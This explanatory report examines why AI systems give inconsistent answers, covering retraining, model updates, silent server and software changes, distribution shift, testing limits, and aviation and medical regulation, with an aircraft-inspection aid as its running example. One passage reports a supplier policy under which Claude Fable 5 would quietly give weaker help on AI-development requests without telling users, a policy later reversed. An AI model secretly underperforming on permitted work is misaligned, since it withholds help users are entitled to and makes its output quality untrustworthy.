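Better models alone may not solve this problem soon. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be consistent, but they argue that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents reach it, a model that always fails on the same tasks will be easier to work around than an equally accurate one that fails on different tasks each time.

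Kelly and colleagues at Google partly checked this argument with more recent models. They tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team finished writing its questions in July 2026. The test has 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, clause order or the layout of a picture. The models had no tools and gave one reply per question.

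The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. It is calculated by multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four versions. One wrong answer among the 24 collected for a family cuts that family's score from 100% to 33%. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. The table shows results for some of the 18 models, including one at two settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

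| Model and reasoning effort | Single try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
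| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

On these questions, more capable models were mostly more repeatable. The gap between "at least one of four" and "all four" is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's answer hardly ever changes from right to wrong when the same question is asked again. It scores 92.4% on the strictest measure, and most of the shortfall comes from a few questions it gets wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always gets wrong, and about half from questions it gets right only some of the time.

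For short questions, then, the expectation that more capable models will be more reliable looks better supported than the Princeton results suggest. This does not show that agents are now as reliable on long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the rest of the work. The newest models in the Princeton study date from May 2026.

Repeatability can also depend on the effort setting the customer chooses. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, but the share it got right all four times fell to 90.7%. A department that chose low effort to save money could lose much of the model's consistency. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well at low effort as at its highest.

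Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions. On the strictest measure, moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers, and the most common were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. This is discouraging for anyone planning to use a general-purpose model to inspect photographs of machine parts.

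Failures were also hard to predict from one version of a question to the next. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of questions, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. They gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version and 11 in total on the other three. An operator who checks one model's answer against another's may therefore find that both make the same mistake.

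These failure rates are higher than everyday requests would produce, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% rather than 63.0% on the strictest measure if its refusals counted as correct.

The results also do not show that people would be more consistent. The team did not ask its human volunteers to repeat the questions or attempt the variants, and individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

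## How retraining, updates and changing conditions alter behaviour

Rabanser et al. and Kelly et al. sent repeated requests to models that did not change during testing. An operator who relies on a system for a year can't count on it staying the same. The developer may retrain or replace the model, the supplier may change the software around it, and the parts or patients the system handles may come to differ from those in the original tests. A department can prevent or at least trace many of these changes, but it needs different records for each.

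### Retraining on the same data

Training also involves random choices, which depend on a seed. The software fills the model with random starting values and usually presents the examples in a random order. A developer who trains the inspection aid twice on the same photographs with different seeds gets two different models. They will normally be about equally accurate on a standard test, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

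In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the same test. The test gives the developer no reason to prefer one of them, so chance decides which goes into service. This matters because the models often behave differently in new conditions.

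Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those photographs, so any model that did as well as possible on them would have used it, whatever the seed. With underspecification, models trained from different seeds may get the same test score even though one depends heavily on a shortcut and another hardly uses it.

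The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but two of these models typically gave different labels to 16% of the test images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51% of images, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on clean images did not help to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Versions of a larger classifier trained on far more images disagreed less often, but they still differed on 6.4% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

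In a medical experiment closer to the inspection aid, researchers made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. They then tested the versions on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions had confidence scores that matched outcomes about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the new type the two versions' scores related to outcomes quite differently.

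In another experiment, researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Neither change should matter much to a model that has learned the signs of kidney injury, but predictions got worse, by amounts that varied between versions. Even when two versions differed only in their random seed, most of their changed decisions occurred at different points in patients' records.

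A test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to others with the same design or training data. A department that runs its own model can freeze the model file and record a hash, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anything in the file changes. The developer should also record the random seed, the training data and the software versions. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same photographs, the department has a new model and needs to test it again, including with the cameras and lighting expected in use.

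### Updates that raise accuracy and add errors

A retrained model may well be more accurate on average than the old version, but it can still get cases wrong that the old version got right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call such a case a negative flip, and the share of all cases that flip this way the negative flip rate.

Suppose an update raises the inspection aid's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and the department runs both versions on the same 1,000 photographs with known answers.

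| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version corrects 50 errors and introduces 30, so the negative flip rate is 3%. This rate can't be calculated from the accuracy figures alone, which are consistent with anything from 0 to 80 negative flips. Of the new version's 80 errors, 30 (37.5%) were not made by the old version. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact. The new errors may be more dangerous than the old ones, because the technician has had no chance to learn where to expect them.

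An update can introduce new errors even when overall accuracy stays the same or improves. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips, where the new model gets wrong an image the old one got right, on about 5.2% of images. Replacing a much older and weaker classifier with one of these copies still caused negative flips on 3% of images.

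A developer could avoid negative flips altogether by copying the old model, but then nothing would improve. The aim is to imitate it only where it was right. Yan and colleagues first tried giving extra weight in training to the images that the old model had classified correctly, which made little difference. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new model's logits move away from the old model's. For each image, the penalty is:

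(α + β × c) × ½ × (sum of squared differences between new and old logits)

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and the developer chooses α and β. With α = 1 and β = 5, for example, the penalty for differing from the old model is six times as large for an image the old model got right as for one it got wrong.

The researchers also tried ensembles, which average the logits of several separately trained models. Averaging cancels out some of the random variation between training runs, so two ensembles tend to differ less than two single models. The table shows their results when the old and new models had the same design. The last column is the negative flip rate divided by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This ratio accounts for the ensembles' lower error rate.

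| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate | Relative to unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 30% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 29.34% | 5.72% | 28% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 11% |
| Ensembles, old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% | 9% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.18 points. The ensembles did slightly better but had about 16 times as many parameters, and Yan and colleagues consider them impractical for large services. These results come from image classifiers, so they do not show how well the method would work on a language model's summaries. An update can also make a model less secure. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how the new model may be open to tampering on particular inputs where the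 old one resisted it.

Only the developer can use these training methods, but the department can keep the old version available, run both versions on its own photographs and examine each negative flip before it switches. A missed crack deserves more attention than a scratch mislabelled as a dent, although each counts as one flip.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A customer who uses a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, drew wide attention to this problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step.

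In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, figures that Scientific American repeated in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But every number was prime, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They argued that the test showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability.

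Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite. The criticism was therefore right about June, but a March version that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, not 84%. The two groups probably got different results for March because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version could apparently recognise the easy cases.

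Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version no longer wrote out any steps. The March version had scored only 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, users have little reason to care whether a model has lost an ability or merely needs a new prompt, since their existing way of working fails either way.

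The March and June versions were snapshots, dated versions that OpenAI let customers request by name. A customer could keep the March version's behaviour by requesting that snapshot, but at the time OpenAI maintained each snapshot for only a few months.

A model that has not changed can also give worse answers because of faults in the servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. From August 5, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.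 Some had many messages misrouted because the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server.

The second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer containing Thai characters. The third affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut could return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Unlike a rounding difference, which only swaps nearly tied tokens, this fault could remove a token that was clearly the most probable.

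Anthropic took weeks to identify the faults. Its evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so two customers of the same model could have had quite different experiences. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

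In spring 2026, the software around the model caused a similar episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users about the change in the product, but most kept the new default, and it restored the old one on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed this on April 10.
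- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep messages between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The three changes did not affect programs that sent requests directly to the same models through Anthropic's programming interface. A Claude Code user who noted the model's name and version would have missed them all. Detailed logs were more useful. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). The symptoms she reported broadly fit Anthropic's account, though it does not confirm everything in her audit.

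A supplier may also limit answers on purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the technical documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After strong criticism, the company agreed to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Few inspection departments would have triggered this limit, but under the original policy a customer who got a poor answer could not have known whether it reflected the model's ability or a deliberate limit.

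Customers can reduce their exposure to changes by requesting a dated version where the supplier offers one and by setting options such as reasoning effort explicitly, since a supplier can change a default. For each request, they should log the time, platform, model name, settings, software version and full answer. They can also send the same questions regularly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 existing tests every day or every month.

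Such a check needs enough questions to separate a real change from ordinary variation. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its daily score will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a lasting drop of 3 points would be hard to spot in one day's results. With 2,500 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.6 points.

### Session history, documents and learning during use

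Even when the supplier changes nothing, a system may respond differently because of what happened earlier. A technician may type only "Summarise this finding", but the software can add standing instructions, earlier messages, saved notes about the user and passages from maintenance documents, and the model processes all of this text together. If the technician has spent the morning discussing corrosion, the model may be more likely to mention corrosion when summarising an ambiguous mark than it would be in a new session.

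The Claude Code bug of March 2026 shows how much conversation history can matter. The software normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to decide what to do next. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again at every later turn and left only the most recent block. The agent kept working with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed repetition and odd decisions.

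Two people could therefore send the same request to the same model and get different results because one of them had taken a long break during the session. A tester who opened a new session each time would have missed the problem. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Changes to retrieved documents can also change a model's answers. If somebody replaces a repair manual on Tuesday, the same question may produce a different recommendation on Wednesday, and the new answer may be better. The department can record the exact text sent to the model, including the version of each document, so that an investigator can repeat the request later. It can also start a new session for every part, switch off saved notes and keep a frozen copy of the document collection for tests. With a commercial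 service, the log may be incomplete because the supplier can add text that the customer does not see.

Some systems also keep learning during use, so their learned numbers change. Suppose the inspection aid adjusts its model each time a technician corrects a label. Two hangars that start with identical aids will have different models within days, because their technicians see different parts and make different corrections. A run of corrections on painted surfaces might also make the aid worse on bare metal.

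The corrections may also be a biased sample. If technicians examine only the parts labelled "damage", they will correct false alarms but rarely discover missed cracks. The aid will then learn to raise fewer alarms, and nothing in its feedback will show that it is missing more damage. Checking a random sample of parts labelled "no damage" would help technicians find what the aid missed.

Freezing such a system takes away its main advantage, but the department can collect corrections for a month and apply them together. It can then save the old model, test the new one for negative flips and return to the old one if necessary. If the aid must learn continuously, the department needs to save copies of the model regularly and record every correction in order, since applying the same corrections in a different order can produce a different model.

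### When the cases change

An unchanged model, with the same settings and documents, can become less useful when it starts receiving different cases. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it now receives. For the inspection aid, a new camera might change the photographs, or parts from a new manufacturer might have harmless surface marks that look like cracks.

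A change in the mix of cases can affect how often the aid's warnings are right, even when each type of case looks the same as before. Suppose the aid flags 95% of damaged parts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 of the day's 1,000 parts are damaged, it flags 95 of them and 45 sound parts, so 68% of its warnings are right. If better maintenance reduces the number of damaged parts to 20, it flags 19 of them and 49 sound parts, so only 28% of its warnings are right. The aid will seem much less trustworthy to the technician, although it has not changed.

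Conditions in hospitals changed suddenly in spring 2020 as COVID-19 spread. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, including at most one per patient per day, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

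Between the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. This was partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. The total number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, this fall alone would have raised the share to only 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and was still rising two weeks later.

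These figures support the nurses' complaint about workload, but they do not show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They mention distribution shift as a possible cause, citing an earlier article by Finlayson and colleagues, but many of the new patients were also gravely ill. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert could correctly identify such a patient and still be unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. Pausing the alerts was reasonable for overstretched staff, even if the model was performing as well as before.

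Slower changes are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than among 100 patients from the training period. A ward might easily attribute the extra missed case to chance. The researchers also tested a method that used 1,500 recent records without known outcomes, and it missed about as many cases as a model retrained conventionally on data up to 2016.

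That comparison used stored records. Most clinical prediction models have been evaluated only this way, according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, and researchers know much less about how they perform in live use.

Nobody can keep the mix of patients or parts from changing. The inspection department can keep the same camera, lighting and image settings, and it can record any change to them along with the type and supplier of each part. It should also track how often the aid reports damage, because that figure is available every day, whereas accuracy can be measured only after inspectors have examined the parts. A sudden change in the figure, like the one in the sepsis alerts, could come from the model or from the conditions it works in, but either way the department should start checking parts by hand. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals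 need to be able to assess alerts quickly and switch them off, so somebody needs the authority to do that before the alerts start to rise.

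## What variation does to testing and safety approval

Engineers usually test conventional software by giving it inputs whose correct outputs they already know. Suppose a maintenance program must reject any part with a measured crack longer than 2 mm. A tester enters 2.1 mm, expects "reject" and records a pass if the program returns it. The test depends on four conditions: a specification defines the right answer, the tester has an expected result to compare with the output, the program gives the same output every time the test is repeated, and nobody changes the program afterwards. When all four hold, the tester never needs to try 2.1 mm again, but none of them fully holds for the inspection aid.

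### Where conventional tests break down

The aid has no complete specification, because nobody can write down what a crack looks like in every photograph. Anyone who could state the right output for every input could probably write a conventional program instead, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator. The developer instead sets a broad requirement such as "find damage" and relies on the training photographs for the detail. The photographs don't settle every detail, which is why D'Amour and colleagues could train models on the same images and get different answers on new ones.

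Expected results are also hard to establish. A tester needs an inspector's verdict on each photograph, and two inspectors may disagree about whether a faint line is a crack or a scratch. The written summary has no single correct wording. Dstl notes that testers cannot automatically run large numbers of tests without an easy way to describe the correct output. It considers rules containing "always" or "never" especially valuable for assurance. For example, if every summary has to end with one of three set recommendations, a simple program can check that the aid never recommends returning to service a part labelled "damage".

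Sampling and changes in batch size mean that a pass on one run shows only that the aid can give the right answer. A tester can make the aid repeatable with a fixed seed and a deterministic serving mode, but if the department later switches to the faster normal mode, the technician will be using a slightly different system from the one that passed. Equipment in the field may also store numbers less precisely than the computers used for training, so Dstl suggests running most or all of the tests on the operational hardware.

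A developer who changes a trained model has to repeat all the tests, because a change meant to fix one kind of error can alter the output for any input, and Adelard considers it infeasible to predict these effects in all but the simplest models. With a conventional program, engineers test the new feature and rerun only some of the older tests to check that nothing else has broken. Evidence about a trained model can also go out of date when nobody has changed the model, for example when a supplier changes a default setting or the department buys a new camera. If a system learns during use, an assurer would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

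Testers of conventional software also save work by trying a few values and inferring what happens in between. If the maintenance program rejects cracks of 2.1 mm and 50 mm, it very probably rejects one of 10 mm too. A trained model's output can change sharply between similar inputs, so passing on two photographs does not guarantee that it will pass on one that looks halfway between them. Kelly and colleagues found something similar when leading models failed on one version of a question but answered three close variants correctly every time.

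Vanderlinde, Robinson and Mashford conclude that traditional assurance techniques have proved ineffective against the unpredictable and changing behaviour of AI. Adelard, by contrast, expects much existing good practice to remain useful, particularly strict records of every version of the data and model, but warns that these methods will provide less confidence than they do for conventional software.

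A frozen model's errors are systematic in principle, because particular inputs cause them. Since nobody can list those inputs, Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. An assurer can then use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often they happen.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the aid fails on a share p of cases, and a tester tries it on n independent cases drawn at random from those it will meet in service. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

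(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the aid makes no errors on 100 test cases, the test supports the claim that it fails on fewer than 3% of cases, which could still mean 30 failures a day at 1,000 images a day. An error-free test on 3,000 cases supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, or at most about one failure a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to fix the error, the department has a new model and the count of test cases restarts from zero.

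The number n must include only cases in which the failure could have occurred. The aid can miss a crack only in a photograph of a damaged part, so if 10% of the parts are damaged, a test on 3,000 photographs includes only about 300 that count toward n. Even if the aid finds the damage in all 300, the test supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

Running the same cases several times looks like a cheap way to increase n, but the runs are not independent. A photograph that fools the aid once will probably fool it again. Statisticians measure this with a within-case correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same case are no more alike than runs on different cases and 1 if all runs on a case have the same outcome. When a tester makes m runs on each case and N runs in total, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

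N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If runs on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.8, ten runs on each of 100 photographs are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 122, independent runs. For an aid that fails on 10% of runs overall, this correlation means that a second run on the same photograph would fail 82% of the time after a failure and 2% of the time after a success.

If all 1,000 runs succeed, the upper bound is therefore about 2.5%, not 0.3%. Making 100 runs on each photograph would raise the equivalent number only from 122 to 125, whereas one run on each of 1,000 different photographs would give 1,000. In a perfectly repeatable system, ρ is 1 and extra runs on the same photograph add nothing to n. A tester still needs some repeat runs to measure how much the answers vary, but new cases are much more useful for estimating how often the aid fails.

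The figure of 122 is approximate here because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a test with no failures. A test with no failures also provides no data for estimating ρ, so the tester has to take it from earlier results or assume a high value. Different cases can also be correlated, as with 50 photographs of one turbine blade, which are not 50 independent cases.

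The bound applies only to the version and conditions tested. If 150 of the 3,000 photographs show wet parts, a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 2% on wet parts (3/150), even though the overall bound is 0.1%. If none of the 3,000 were taken at night, the test gives no bound for night work.

Testing every update takes a lot of inspectors' time. If inspectors can check 100 new photographs a day, a test on 3,000 takes 30 working days, and a supplier that updates the model every month would replace it before the test had finished. The department can rerun stored photographs much faster because it already has the inspectors' verdicts. But if developers keep using the errors on those photographs to improve the model, it may do better on them than on new ones. Dstl and Adelard both warn about this problem, called overfitting. The department can reduce it by hiding some photographs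 from developers and regularly adding recent ones.

### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Statistical testing can support a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it is impractical for the strictest safety targets. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use commercial aircraft as an example. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, which works out at about one per billion flight hours. If an assurer knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. A billion hours of testing would take one copy of the system around 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies more than a century.

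Regulators can still approve aircraft software because engineers also have good reasons to believe that it contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if an assurer is already 95% sure of this, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be free of failures. The assurer can also proceed in stages. A few aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in their first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, which would take about six weeks with ten copies running day and night. The first year's experience then supports approval for the second.

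A trained model may not qualify for this tenfold gain, because the assurer's 95% confidence comes from understanding how the software works and why it is safe. Nobody understands a model with millions or billions of learned numbers that well.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of responses. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, or guards, that they can assure by conventional means. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers gather evidence about the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on guards but accept that most systems will need some of both.

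In the inspection aid, one guard could reject blurred or dark photographs, and another could send every part above a certain age to an inspector, whatever label the model gives it. Engineers can test such rules thoroughly, and the rules work the same way however much the model's answers vary. But neither rule can detect cracks in a photograph. A guard that could would need its own image recognition, with much the same uncertainty. Self-driving cars have the same problem, because a guard that prevents collisions also has to detect other vehicles.

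For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, among other things, using several different AI components. If two models each miss 2% of cracks and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.04% of cracks. If they share half of their misses, both will miss 1%. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same version of a question, which suggests that an assurer should not count on errors being unrelated.

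Dstl says that a well-assured conventional monitor reduces the confidence that an assurer needs in the AI. Some confidence is still necessary, because a system that keeps retreating to a safe state is not much use. For example, if the aid's guards sent 60% of parts to an inspector, the department might doubt that the aid was worth buying. Dstl adds that developers may need to build safety controls from other technology if nobody can make a convincing case for the AI.

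The UK nuclear industry normally justifies computer-based systems in two ways: the developer shows excellent practice throughout production, and an independent team assesses the finished system. According to Adelard, both provide less support for a trained model, because the industry has not settled on good practice for AI development and independent assessors can often only feed in inputs and look at the outputs. Adelard therefore recommends examining the whole system around the AI, including the people, before analysing the model.

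Adelard does not assume that a human supervisor is an adequate safeguard. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, know what to do and have time to do it. Otherwise, they become a "liability sink", Adelard's term for someone who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. Adelard is more hopeful about uses such as maintenance, where people may be able to verify an output before anyone acts on it. It also notes that developers can bias a system towards safer mistakes, as when an access-control system refuses entry in doubtful cases. The inspection aid could lean towards "damage" in the same way, but it would then raise more false alarms. The report is advice to the regulator and does not create new rules for nuclear operators.

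### Agreeing on changes in advance

US medical-device law addresses the problem that each update makes earlier evidence out of date. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

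Suppose a company sells a model that detects eye disease and expects clinics to buy a new type of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on photographs from that camera, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of diseased eyes in a fresh test. The company still has to collect new evidence, but it has already agreed with the FDA on what results would be good enough. An update could meet a target for average performance and still make errors on cases the old version got right, so a careful plan would also limit these negative flips. The plan covers only changes that the company makes on purpose, so it would not help with a faulty server or a sudden change in the mix of patients.

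Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale similarly do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no general numerical threshold. "Consistently" presumably refers to the level of performance, so a system could comply even if some individual answers changed from run to run.

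These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* explains. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices and aviation in the second group. In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through the industry's own safety rules, which are still being written.

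### Confidence monitoring in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in setting out what developers should do with confidence scores. Its main guidance is Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). One of the paper's use cases is damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images, which makes the paper closely relevant to an aid that inspects aircraft parts.

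EASA asks the company seeking approval to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. Tests must show that the component performs well enough within that range. For the inspection aid, the domain might specify the camera, its distance from the part, the range of brightness and the types of metal. The system should then monitor whether its inputs stay within these limits.

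EASA wants the system to check the distribution of inputs as well as their range. If this month's photographs are all within the approved range of brightness but nearly all close to the dark end, the aid is working on a different mix from the one in its tests, which a check on single photographs would miss.

The table summarises the concept paper's objectives for monitoring and confidence. The examples are invented.

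| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Example for the inspection aid |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | A score of 0.93 beside "no damage" |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the operational design domain | A warning that this week's photographs are unusually dark |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within set performance limits | A warning that the share of parts labelled "damage" has doubled |
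| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays within a specified level | A flag on any label scored below 0.9 |
| EXP-08 | A record of what these checks find | A log entry for every warning and flag |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions for responding to the checks | A rule that a technician examines every flagged part by hand |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions | A message about a dirty lens before the part returns to service |

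EXP-18 and EXP-19 are about helping the operator, whom EASA calls the end user, act on the monitoring. Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should explain how to respond when the system reports low confidence or inputs from outside its operational design domain. A developer who displayed a score of 0.62 without telling the technician how to respond would not meet this objective. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe conditions "to enable them to take appropriate corrective action in a timely manner". A monthly report on a dirty lens would come too late for parts already back in service.

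None of the objectives in the table requires the aid to give the same output twice. In its explanation of EXP-07, EASA assumes that outputs "may not always be fully reliable" and therefore asks that the system compute its confidence.

The objectives leave a lot for the applicant to decide. EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence but sets no minimum for calibration or discrimination, so an aid that gave every photograph the same score would arguably meet its wording. EXP-07 depends on a threshold that the applicant must specify and justify. EXP-05 refers to the conditions in which performance "is guaranteed", but tests of a trained model would normally support only a statistical bound.

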